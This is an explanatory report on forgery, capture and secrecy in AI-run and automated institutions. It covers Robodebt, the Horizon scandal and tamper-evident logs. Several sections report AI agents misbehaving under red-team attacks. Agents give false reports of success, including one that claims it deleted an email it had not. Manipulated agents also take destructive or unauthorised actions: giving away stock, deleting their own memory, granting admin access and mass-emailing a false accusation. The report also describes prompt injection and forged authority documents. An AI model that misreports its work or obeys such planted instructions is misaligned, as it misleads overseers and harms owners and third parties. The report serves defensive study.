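# Forgery, capture and secrecy in AI-run institutions: the threats and the safeguards

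## What is an AI-run institution, and where can it be attacked?

An AI-run institution is an organisation in which AI systems or automated rules make a substantial share of the decisions, whether formally or in practice. It may be a welfare agency, a purchasing department, a court office or a shop. The definition includes cases where an official signs every decision but lacks the time or permission to change one. The technology need not be advanced, so a welfare agency that uses a fixed formula to raise debts against recipients qualifies if its staff no longer look at the results.

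There are three main ways to turn such an institution against the people it serves. Forgery means making or altering a record, an identity or an authorisation so that the institution acts on something false. Capture means an interested party gains lasting control over how the institution decides, against its stated purpose. Secrecy is any condition that stops affected people or overseers from learning how the institution decides. It can arise without anyone being at fault, for example from a supplier's confidentiality clause or a model whose workings nobody can read.

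### From advice to decision

Much of the government use of AI so far is advisory. The security writer Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders collected examples in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier on Security, 2025). In 2023, a Colombian judge became the first to publicly use AI in making a ruling. A year later, the US circuit judge Kevin Newsom began using models for second opinions on the plain meaning of words in statutes. A fifth of state-level legislative staff in the United States reported using AI. Schneier and Sanders conclude that AI is already used in governing people but will not fully govern them soon. A court is not AI-run if its judge consults a chatbot and then writes his own opinion, though they point out that he may have no duty to disclose the consultation.

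Benefit decisions go further, and Australia already uses its Integrated Assessment Tool to set the level of home-care support for older people. Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026), a Vietnamese news agency report, summarised a critical study by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian research body. The study found that the tool frequently underestimated what people needed and that assessors were not allowed to correct its results, so the software decides even though a person is present throughout. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) described a similar design for disability support packages, which was still a plan in April 2026. According to the article, a reviewer can only order a new assessment and have the system decide again.

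Announcements about AI in government, such as Albania's of an AI minister, are a poor guide to what is actually in operation. In the United States, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) introduced an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" meant to eliminate about half of nearly 200,000 federal rules. Schneier and Sanders, in *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security, 2025), found few successful automations and little saving in DOGE's record. A programme of the US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services was closer to operation at the end of 2025. It pays vendors that use AI to reject requests for treatment judged wasteful. According to a reader's comment under the essay, the programme is limited to six states and a select set of services, and a human clinician reviews denials. The model's influence on these decisions depends on how often the clinician disagrees with it.

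Small businesses can hand over more. An AI agent, a model that can take actions such as ordering stock or sending messages, can manage a shop day to day. One agent managed a vending machine in a newsroom this way.

### A fictional procurement office

Suppose a public office awards 1,000 contracts a year, with five bids for each. It works like this:

1. Suppliers send in their bids. Each bid carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone can check.
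2. A language model scores the bids under written rules, which give price 60% of the marks and quality 40%. The rules reach the model through its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a language model before any user input.
3. The software issues the award to the highest scorer and authorises payment.
4. The office keeps a log of bids, scores, rules and awards. Next to each file it stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if any part of the file changes.
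5. Losing bidders receive the scores and may appeal to a small human panel.

Forgery can enter at almost every step. A bidder may attach a false safety certificate, and a valid signature will not expose it, because the signature shows which key signed the document, not whether the document is true. A bidder may also try prompt injection, which means placing text in material a model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For example, the bidder could use white type in an annex to hide an instruction to give full marks for quality. This counts as forgery because the bidder's text passes for an order from the office. Later in the process, someone could fake a payment approval or rewrite the log. The hash helps against rewriting only if someone outside the forger's reach holds an earlier copy of the hash.

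Capture happens mainly at step 2, through whoever writes the rules, supplies the model or edits the system prompt. It can also happen at step 5, through whoever appoints the panel. A single bribed decision is ordinary corruption, which becomes capture if the briber's control lasts. Secrecy arises wherever a bidder cannot see the rules in force, or the supplier will not let the panel examine the model.

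Forgery, capture and secrecy work best together. Suppose firm A scores 90 for price and 60 for quality, and firm B scores 70 and 85. Under the published rules, A gets 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 points and B gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 85 = 76, so A should win. But the manager who operates the model has a hidden stake in B and changes the weights in the system prompt to 50/50. A now gets 75 points and B gets 77.5, so B wins this contract and others like it. This capture leaves the wrong weights in the log, so the manager forges the log by restoring the 60/40 weights and raising B's quality score from 85 to 95, which brings B to 80 points. Firm A gets a letter with its own correct score of 78 and a winning score of 80, which looks consistent with the published rules. Secrecy prevents A from seeing B's bid or the system prompt, and the appeal panel reads the forged log.

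Forgery can also come before capture. For example, a forged message from the director could give an outsider the right to edit the system prompt. Attackers can also target the overseers. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which compares government AI systems under different kinds of regime, found that centralised systems face fewer internal and legal checks and that their oversight is susceptible to capture. Splitting a system across many bodies doesn't fully solve the problem, since the paper also found that fragmented systems carry risks of their own.

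### Robodebt: harm without an attacker

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government introduced in 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments, did enormous damage even though nobody attacked it. The lawyer Raymond Sun said in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that it was "not technically an AI system", but it fits the definition above. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission, the public inquiry into the scheme, which found "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and notifying people of them during the online phase.

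According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the department took a person's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had declared for each fortnight. This works for somebody on a steady wage. But if a person earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits with no income, averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of 26 fortnights, so 13 truthful declarations of zero look false. The recipient then had to show that the debt did not exist.

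According to LSJ, the Robodebt scheme was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week in the weeks before Christmas 2016. The Federal Court of Australia, in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion, raised against about 433,000 people. The government had recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. It admitted in that case that it had no proper legal basis for debts based on averaging. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) records that heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme going until November 2019. Evidence from the inquiry undid the first settlement, and Justice Beach (2026) approved a new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the new settlement at A$548.5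 million and the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

Some of this was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) examined six people whom the inquiry had referred to it and cleared four, including the former prime minister Scott Morrison. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that the other two, both officials, had engaged in corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, in 2017. Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout* adds that Wilson failed to hand over legal advice from 2014 warning that averaging would need a change in the law. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into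 Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the commission did not refer either official for prosecution because it had too little admissible evidence.

Secrecy prolonged the harm from Robodebt, and deceit helped to start it, but no outsider broke in and no interested party diverted the scheme from what the government had approved. Signatures and hashes would not have stopped it, because each notice was a genuine record of an unlawful calculation. But the commission thought it "very likely", as quoted in Information Age, that competent independent legal advice would have blocked the programme unless Parliament changed the law.

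### What automation changes

Officials forged records and captured agencies long before computers. Automation changes the scale of these abuses and the chances of catching them, sometimes for the better.

The most obvious change is speed. Information Age reports that Robodebt's planners expected 867,000 interventions over three years, when the department had staff for fewer than 30,000 manual investigations a year. Working manually, staff could have handled about a tenth of the planned number, and a bad rule would have hurt about a tenth as many people before somebody noticed.

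Another weakness is that every copy of a model is identical. Ten procurement officers with 100 contracts each have different habits and blind spots, and someone who bribes one of them reaches only 100 contracts. If one model scores all 1,000, a hidden instruction that fools it once will probably fool it again. Schneier and Sanders have the same worry about the courts. They accept judges choosing their own AI tools, but not one company's product dominating the judiciary. Uniformity also helps honest inspectors, who can give the model the same bid twice with only the bidder's name changed. This test is hard to run on an official who remembers the first version.

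Automation also removes people who might object. The Australian home-care assessors can see a wrong result but are not allowed to correct it. Objections help only if somebody has to answer them, however. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* lists public servants among those who raised concerns over almost five years while ministers dismissed or ignored them. The statement comes from a rival of the party that ran the scheme, but the scheme's long survival supports it.

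Software can leave far more to inspect than a human official, who may act on a hunch and write nothing down. An automated office can store every input, every score and the exact version of the prompt. But these records have gaps. *From Democracies to Autocracies* found that information was most seriously lacking on the design, development and testing of systems, under every type of regime. For example, an office could have a complete log of 5,000 scored bids but no record of why anyone trusted the model to score them.

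### Seven wider threats

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, gives a broader account. It treats government as a loop in which institutions take in the public's demands, turn them into decisions, and report back in a form that people can contest. It then describes seven ways AI can break the loop. The table's right-hand column relates each one to forgery, capture and secrecy.

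| Threat model | Mechanism | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| Belief homogenization | Many people rely on a few similar models, and the range of public argument narrows | None |
| Belief reinforcement | Personalised assistants harden what each user already thinks | None |
| Congested bureaucracy | Cheap AI-written submissions exceed what staff can read | None directly |
| Epistemic flood | Plausible content costs far less to make than to check | Forgery, but in public debate |
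| Unauditable authority | Nobody can reconstruct how a decision came about | Secrecy |
| Normative centralization | A government that buys a model also gets its developer's values | Capture |
| Power concentration | Institutions come to need citizens less and AI providers more | Capture |

Most of these need no attacker. Congestion, for example, can happen even when everyone involved behaves reasonably. The procurement office has 4,000 losing bids a year, and if a chatbot can draft a decent appeal in a minute, most losing bidders may as well send one. The panel then has to use a model to sort the appeals, or make it harder to appeal. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues expect such barriers to fall hardest on people with few resources. The barriers would also help a forger, since fewer appeals mean fewer people checking the log.

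Their account of unauditable authority gives three reasons why secrecy is harder to overcome in an AI-run institution than in an ordinary one. First, a model can give reasons for its decision, but those may not reflect how it reached the decision, and nobody can yet cross-examine it as a court would an official. Second, there are too many decisions to review one by one. Third, trade secrets and contracts may keep investigators away from the model even when they have the tools to study it. Better research on how models work would ease the first problem but not the other two. Robodebt escaped scrutiny even without the first problem. Its formula fits in a sentence, but an official withheld legal advice.

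Normative centralization is capture only in a broad sense, because the developer need not want control over anybody. It writes a document that sets out how its model should behave, governments buy the model, and the developer's defaults shape decisions where no voter chose them. The problem comes from a model that works as intended. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues accept that buyers can reduce the risk by adjusting a model through system prompts or further training, or by running one whose weights are public, but they think it will persist where governments lack the skill or the mandate to make the changes.

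The draft argues mostly from political theory and from related cases such as social media, so it is better evidence that these mechanisms are plausible than of how common they are. It also responds to the objection that societies will adapt, as they did to the printing press, by arguing that the time for adapting may have shrunk from decades to years.

None of the seven covers the forgery of an institution's own records. The closest case in the draft is the robocall campaign of January 2024, which used a synthetic voice of Joe Biden and the spoofed caller ID of a local political official to urge an estimated 25,000 people in New Hampshire to save their votes for November. Investigators in several states set about tracing the calls. The campaign had to persuade thousands of voters to have any effect, whereas a forger in the procurement office only has to deceive one model or change one line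 in a log.

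## How do false records get into an AI-run institution?

False records come from outsiders, from insiders with access to a trusted database, and from AI systems that report work they have not done. Outsiders are the easiest to study, because journalists and researchers can submit false records themselves without breaking into anything.

### A forged board meeting

In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, a start-up that experiments with agent-run businesses, installed a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom and let an agent called Claudius run it for three weeks. According to The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Claudius started with $1,000, took requests from staff over Slack, searched the web for suppliers, set prices and tracked the stock. The machine was a cabinet and a fridge with a payment screen and no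 sensors, so Claudius relied entirely on text that people or other software supplied.

The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and kept to its rules while a handful of people used the channel. Then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine, and it announced a two-hour giveaway. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, invented a company rule about disclosing people's identities, told Claudius it was breaking the rule, and demanded that it stop charging. Claudius set every price to zero. It also approved a PlayStation 5, a live fish and wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation.

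After a week Anthropic switched to a second version, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now place orders of up to $80 without human approval, but a second agent, Seymour Cash, supervised it as chief executive. For a while this worked, and Claudius went back to refusing discounts. Then Long returned with two forgeries. The first was a PDF that purported to make the business a Delaware public-benefit corporation with a duty to bring fun to the newsroom. The second was a set of board minutes that listed people from the Slack channel as directors and recorded the board's decision to suspend Seymour's approval authority and all sales for profit.

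Both agents spotted the forgery. Claudius told Seymour that the minutes appeared to be fabricated and an attempt to usurp its authority. Seymour replied that Long had to get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting on the record, and that Claudius should not act on the minutes until then. A careful company secretary would have done much the same. But nothing outside the conversation enforced this requirement. The two agents kept discussing it, Seymour accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

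Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because the conversation had filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that attacks the company's own systems, added that this model had fewer guardrails than the ones customers use. That makes the result less alarming for ordinary products, but a real office also builds up long histories, which could cause the same problem.

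Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the changes the company made between versions of the project, which it also ran in its own offices. Anthropic gave the agent Claudius customer records, item costs and a web browser, and made it look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Requiring such procedures was among the changes that helped most. Seymour, the agent acting as chief executive, helped much less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it granted requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic notes that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots, which makes them poorly suited to checking documents for each other.

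None of these changes verified who had written a document. Anthropic also added no new defences against manipulation, although an employee at its offices had already manipulated Claudius. When staff were voting on a name for the chief executive agent, the employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted the same way. Claudius accepted the claim and eventually announced that a human colleague was now chief executive. The people running the experiment had to take control back.

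In March 2026, a Delaware court rejected a very similar forgery in Berg v. Bar-Lavi, which the law firm Reed Smith summarises in *Delaware Court of Chancery Rejects Corporate Takeover Attempt Based on Fabricated Documents*. Ami Shafrir Berg claimed to be the sole stockholder of Tracki, a GPS tracker company. In August 2025, he used a written consent and a stock ledger dated 2019 to declare the two directors removed and himself appointed. Forensic analysis showed that the forger had used a consent from 2020 as the template for the one dated 2019. The two matched except in the provisions that gave Berg power, which were in a different font. Berg had also described Tracki for years, in financial papers and court filings, as a subsidiary of another company. Even a genuine consent would have failed, because nobody had ever validly elected the "sole director" who supposedly signed it.

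Claudius had doubted the minutes at once, and the court was no more suspicious. But the court could compare the paper with evidence that the forger did not control, and the forger's opponents had a strong reason to look for flaws. The court halved the legal fees it awarded these opponents because of their own misconduct, which included perjury by one of them. About seven months passed between Berg's attempt and the judgment. That may be reasonable for deciding who owns a company, but it would be too slow for the fictional procurement office described earlier, which handles 5,000 bids a year.

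### Impersonation and a rulebook that changed

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested six agents that had more power than Claudius had. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to memory, messaging and tools. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a Discord chat server, and was allowed to run commands and rewrite its own instructions. Four used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had one human owner, and nobody else was supposed to have authority over it. The team invited twenty AI researchers to attack the agents over two weeks. The paper documents eleven main cases and five attempts that did not go as the attackers had planned. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that the weaknesses exist, and did not estimate how often attacks succeed.

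In one case, a researcher tried to impersonate the owner of an agent named Ash by changing a display name on Discord. In the channel where the two had already been talking, Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID did not match and refused the request. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier exchange, so it judged the researcher's identity by the display name and the tone of the messages. It deleted the files that held its memory and settings, took on a new name, and gave the researcher administrative access. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded this way.

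After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same trick, posing as the owner, to have Ash email its whole contact list an invented accusation against a named person. Other members of the lab soon wrote in to ask about it.

In a slower attack, a researcher persuaded the agent Ash to help write rules for the chat server, and kept them on a web page that the researcher could edit. Ash saved the link in its memory. The researcher then added special days on which different rules applied, and reminded Ash to check which day it was. Following the new rules, Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. It also removed people from the server because a planted table listed them as banned, and it shared the link with other agents without being asked.

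This rulebook was authentic when Ash accepted it, and the forgery came afterwards. Ash had stored only the address of the agreed text. If it had also stored a hash of the text, the first edit would have shown up. A procurement office makes the same mistake if it accepts a bid that links to a price list on the supplier's own website.

Many attempts failed. One researcher hid commands in encoded text and in a picture, then tried fake system settings and fake administrator tags. The agent followed none of the more than 14 variations. Another agent refused to forge the sender's address on an email. An agent named Jarvis had already given a stranger private emails, but when the same person claimed that a bank account number was wrong, it refused to alter the stored emails, although it shared storage with the mail server and could have changed them.

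Two agents also rejected an email from a researcher who falsely claimed to be their real owner, locked out by an impostor. Shapira and colleagues give the agents little credit for this, because they checked the claim by asking the Discord account that the email said the impostor had taken over. A thief in control of that account would have given the same reassuring answer, and an owner who really had lost it would have had no way to regain access. Each agent then took the other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account.

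### Requests from people without authority

Most of the attempts that failed looked like attacks, while the successful ones resembled ordinary business. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested this difference in September 2026. They took ten tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test suite for prompt injection, in which an agent has to read something that another person wrote, such as a bill or the note on a friend's payment. Into that record they put one of three texts:

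- a plain request from somebody involved in the matter to change the task itself, for example by sending a refund to a relative's account
- an injected instruction to do something unrelated to the task
- AgentDojo's standard attack, which poses as a message from the user

Each of three models tried every task four times, which gives 40 runs per cell. The table shows how many times the agent followed the instructions in the text.

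| Text in the record | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request from a person involved | 24 | 24 | 34 |
| Injected instruction | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Standard attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ten tasks is a small sample, and repeated attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. But the gap also appears in Lia and Dipta's main benchmark, BACKDROP, which covers 618 tasks in simulated everyday apps and 16 models. A request from a person without authority made the models fail, on average, 42.2% of the tasks they could otherwise solve, against 9.7% for injected text. The agents were no more careful with money or passwords than with settings that are easy to change back. The drop was larger for more capable models. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 96.6% of the tasks in the clean version and 45.6% with the planted request, while GPT-6 Astra, which held up best among the strong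 models, fell from 90.8% to 66.7%.

The benchmark made it harder for the agents to do well by telling them to make every decision themselves and never ask anyone to confirm. A sensible office would tell them the opposite. But the instructions also told them to do only what the user explicitly asked for, so they had a reason to refuse. The exact figures depend on where Lia and Dipta placed the injected text, which did far more damage in text messages than in emails.

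The note in this test really came from the friend, but the friend didn't have the authority claimed in it. The procurement office would face the same problem if a winning supplier's employee, without authorization, used a genuine company account to request payment into a different bank account. Checking the sender's identity would not reveal the problem in either case.

False labels can also mislead agents about each other. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied systems in which a main agent hands work to four others, one of which has a harmful goal, and sees a label for each. When the researchers swapped the labels showing which agents belonged to the main agent's own model family, the main agent obtained the harmful agent's response nearly three times as often. Even when another agent had contradicted the harmful advice, the main agent acted on it in 72.0%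 of cases on average. That percentage is approximate because a language model scored these runs, and its agreement with human experts on a sample of 96 was good but not perfect.

### Insiders with valid access

If the software acts on whatever is in the database, an insider can enter a false record there without having to fool a model. The US Social Security Administration keeps the Death Master File, the most complete federal list of people who have died. Banks and credit companies buy a public version of it, according to American Banker's *Changes to Social Security death list will affect banks*. In April 2025 the agency added thousands of living immigrants to the file.

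The Social Security Administration (SSA) recorded 6,231 people as dead because of their immigration status. The Department of Homeland Security had told the agency that their parole, a temporary permission to stay in the country, had ended. Early reports put the number at roughly 6,300. The agency's watchdog, the SSA Office of the Inspector General (2025), confirmed the exact figure in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden and stated that the acting commissioner, Leland Dudek, had directed the change.

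The Independent's *What we know about the Social Security Administration* reports that an anonymous official said, without providing evidence, that the people were on a terrorist watch list or had FBI criminal records. The White House hoped that the loss of income would encourage them to leave. Without a Social Security number, a person cannot legally take a job or claim benefits, and many banks will turn them away. People the agency mistakenly records as dead can get a notice to show banks and insurers, but American Banker found no sign that the agency would issue one to this group.

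The SSA reversed the entries in early June 2025 and put a special indicator on the same people's records instead. The Berwyn Group, a data company, saw both the additions and the deletions from outside. Its *SSA Reverses Course on April DMF Additions* describes more than 6,000 new entries that all had the same date of death, April 8, and lacked the usual signs of verification. The company later counted nearly 6,000 deletions in one release, against a weekly average of 200, and found about 407 of the April entries still in the file. The company sells this kind of analysis, and the remaining entries may have been deleted later. But anyone who compared the file with the previous week's copy could have seen that something was wrong.

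Honest mistakes in records are common too. International Business Times UK's *Legally Dead and Cut Off* reports on an audit that found 12,504 living people wrongly recorded as dead among 5.6 million death records, an error rate of 0.22%. A single order in April 2025 produced about half as many false entries. The auditors also found that staff had not properly documented 45% of the corrections, which makes it harder to tell whether a change was a mistake, a repair or a forgery.

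Jeremiah Schofield, a whistleblower who worked at the agency for 25 years, alleges that Homeland Security asked it to mark a further 2.7 million people as dead, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Social Security tried to assign fake death dates to 2.7M people*. He also says that a check of 25 of the names found mostly citizens and lawful permanent residents. Senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) set out his claims in a June letter. The agency replied that it "did not add a list of 2.7 million names", which leaves open whether anyone asked it to. Schofield does not know what happened to the list.

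City officials in Zhengzhou, China, misused a health database in a similar way in June 2022. During the pandemic, a coloured code on a person's phone decided whether they could enter public places, and red was reserved for infected people and their close contacts. Officials turned the codes red for customers of four rural banks that had stopped withdrawals, who were coming to the city to protest. Reuters reported that thousands of people were affected in *Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (2022). Phoebe Zhang reported in the South China Morning Post that the official count was 1,317. Only 446 of them were in Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone, an English-language Chinese news site.

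Shanghai Daily's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* names the two officials who decided to give depositors red health codes, both senior in the city's pandemic command, and says they instructed three others to carry out the decision. One of the five people punished was an executive of a big data company, according to Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China’s Health Code System* (2022). A month after the punishments, Sixth Tone found that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones.

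In both countries, the people who made the false entries had the right to use the system, so stronger logins or signatures would not have helped. The entries lacked the evidence that normally supports them, such as a death report or a positive test. Software can refuse an entry unless another body has supplied that evidence, so an insider would have to forge records in two places. But whoever runs the agency can usually order staff to switch this rule off, so it protects people best when somebody outside the chain of command controls it.

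### When courts trust the computer

The subjects of a false record also have to persuade somebody to believe them over the computer. British sub-postmasters, who run local post office branches, failed to do so for years. In 1999 the Post Office began to introduce Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon could make a branch appear short of money that nobody had taken. The Post Office demanded that sub-postmasters make up the difference. Prosecutors, most often the Post Office itself, obtained more than 900 convictions in cases that relied on Horizon data.

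The law of evidence made these cases easier to win. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and the courts returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. A defendant can challenge the presumption, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and the lists of known bugs, so a sub-postmaster would have needed the other side's records to raise a doubt.

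In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, so the records were open to forgery as well as error. Parliament quashed most of the convictions by statute in 2024 but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it.

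Bringing back the old requirement to certify that the computer was working properly might not be enough for AI systems. Such a certificate makes sense for an accounting program, because every sum has a right answer. But Claudius was arguably working properly when it relied on a forged document and gave away the stock, since no component had failed. A court would need to know what the model had read before it acted and whether anybody had checked it.

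### Reports of work that nobody did

An agent can also create a false record without any forger. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent Ash told a researcher that it had deleted an email containing a secret. In fact, it had reset its own mail program, and its owner could still see the email in the online mailbox. When another researcher complained about a breach of privacy, Ash assured them that the record was gone, though the names were still in the conversation it was working from. Shapira and colleagues point out that a false report like this is worse than a chatbot's wrong answer, because people and other software may base later decisions on it.

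BACKDROP measures how often agents falsely claim success. Its grading software decides whether a task succeeded by inspecting the databases, not the agent's account of events. On average, 81% of failed runs in the clean version ended with a message claiming success. This figure is a poor guide to how often a user would receive a false report, because strong models seldom fail the clean tasks. Multiplying each model's failure rate by its rate of false claims among failed runs gives the share of all its runs that end in a false claim. The right-hand column is for tasks that contained all four of the benchmark's hazards: the request without authority, the injected text, a request to use an app outside the task, and an error message that does not reveal whether an action went through.

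| Model | False success reports, clean tasks | False success reports, all hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2% of runs | 36% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 49% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 39% | 72% |

If the procurement office gave one of these models 1,000 safety certificates to verify, then at a 2% rate the model would mark about 20 as verified without checking them. The real number could be quite different, since the benchmark consists of personal errands. The benchmark may also overstate how often agents make things up. Many of the false reports under hazards come from agents that obeyed the planted request and then reported success, so they had done something, but not what the user wanted. The instructions also told the agents that every task was doable, which may have discouraged them from admitting failure, although they had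 a way to do so.

The ambiguous error message leads to another kind of false record. Suppose an agent sends a payment and gets an error back. If it sends the payment again without checking whether the first one went through, the supplier may receive the money twice while the agent reports one payment. In the tests with only this hazard, agents mishandled the error in about half of runs, and in roughly two-fifths of those the action took effect twice. The strongest models did much better. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each mishandled it in about 12% of runs.

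To keep out false reports, the office should take its records from the system that did the work. For example, it should mark a payment as made only when the bank confirms it, whatever the agent reports.

### Checks at the point of entry

A digital signature is the most direct defence against a forged document. The sender's software computes a hash of the file and signs it with the sender's secret key. The recipient computes the hash again and checks the signature with the matching public key, which the recipient must already have from a reliable source. Long's minutes would have failed this test if the vending business had held the real directors' keys. The check would have to run in ordinary software that the agents could not overrule, because Claudius and Seymour were right to be suspicious but talked themselves out of it.

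Signatures do not help if the signer is lying, if a thief has the key, or if the signer has no right to give the order. The last problem calls for a list of who may do what, again enforced by software outside the model. In the procurement office, a supplier could submit bids and invoices, but only the director's key could change the scoring rules. Even if the model accepted a forged order to change them, it could not carry it out. The list cannot protect decisions that the model itself must make. The model has to award marks for quality, so hidden text in a bid can still push the marks up. Shapira and colleagues regard this weakness as structural, because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text.

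The office can confirm the most important requests through a separate channel. If a supplier's email gives new bank details, a clerk calls the number that was on file before the email arrived. The two agents broke this rule when they asked a possibly stolen account whether it had been stolen. Calls take time, so the office has to limit them to a few kinds of change. If 3% of its 1,000 winning suppliers change banks in a year, the office can easily make the 30 calls, but it can't easily call every bidder about every certificate. Where agents deal with other agents, hiding identity cues may do more good than checking. Mao and colleagues compared three defences and found that hiding these cues helped most consistently, while verifying before acting helped only when the surrounding software passed on enough evidence.

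Content provenance standards extend signatures to a file's history. The best known comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. This could show that a photograph of a finished building site came from an AI image generator. But anyone can remove the record, and most genuine files have never had one, so its absence proves very little. The record also doesn't show whether a photographed document is genuine, so a photograph of a forged certificate can carry a valid one.

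Stricter checks on what enters the records also make errors harder to correct. A living person whom the Social Security Administration has recorded as dead needs a way to correct the entry, and an owner who has lost access to an account needs a way to regain it. A forger can try the same route with the same story. An institution therefore has to choose between letting in some forgeries and leaving some living people recorded as dead.

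## Can records be kept so that nobody can alter them unnoticed?

Yes, they can, as long as somebody outside the institution holds an earlier fingerprint (hash) of the records. A tamper-evident log is a record that lets people detect, but not prevent, later alteration or deletion. It protects records that have already passed the checks at entry. The fictional procurement office keeps only a hash next to each file, so the manager who forged its log could replace both.

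### From a chain to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which every new record contains the hash of the record before it. If the manager edits record 500, its hash no longer matches the one inside record 501. He can update record 501 to match, but this changes its hash too, so he must also update record 502 and every record after it. A computer can do this in a moment. The appeal panel or a bidder can still catch him if they wrote down the last hash before the edit, because the rebuilt chain ends in a different one.

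Chains are slow to check. To show that record 500 belongs to a log of 5,000, the office has to go through the 4,500 records that follow it. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, shortens this work. It hashes records in pairs, then hashes pairs of those hashes, until a single hash, the root, represents the whole log.

Real hashes are too long to work out by hand, so this example uses a two-digit toy hash. A bid's hash is the last two digits of its score times 37. The example combines two hashes by adding three times the left one to seven times the right one and keeping the last two digits. The log holds eight bids, and the first five compete for the contract that firm A should have won.

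| | Bid 1 | Bid 2 (A) | Bid 3 (B) | Bid 4 | Bid 5 | Bid 6 | Bid 7 | Bid 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 64 | 78 | 76 | 71 | 59 | 83 | 69 | 55 |
| Hash of the bid | 68 | 86 | 12 | 27 | 83 | 71 | 53 | 35 |

The first pair gives 3 × 68 + 7 × 86 = 806, so its hash is 06. The other pairs give 25, 46 and 04. Combining 06 with 25 gives 93 for the first four bids, and combining 46 with 04 gives 66 for the last four. Combining these gives 3 × 93 + 7 × 66 = 741, so the root is 41. The office signs this root together with the date and the number of records, and hands out copies.

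Now the manager changes B's score from 76 to 80. The change moves up the tree:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of bid 3 | 12 | 60 |
| Hash of bids 3 and 4 | 25 | 69 |
| Hash of bids 1 to 4 | 93 | 01 |
| Root | 41 | 65 |

Anyone who kept the signed root of 41 can see that the log has changed, and the signature stops the office from denying that it once vouched for 41.

The manager can easily hide a change from the toy hash. If the manager also lowers bid 4 from 71 to 55, the hash of bids 3 and 4 goes back to 25 and the root to 41. A real hash function has to make such compensating changes practically impossible to find. SHA-256, the usual choice, produces a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same hash.

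Firm A can check that its bid is in the log without seeing the other bids. The office sends it three hashes, called an inclusion proof: 68 for bid 1, 25 for bids 3 and 4, and 66 for bids 5 to 8. Firm A hashes its own score to get 86, combines this with 68 to get 06, then with 25 to get 93, then with 66 to get 41. After the manager's edit, the office would have to send 69 in place of 25, and Firm A would get 65 instead of 41. Firm A would therefore notice the forgery even though the manager did not touch its bid.

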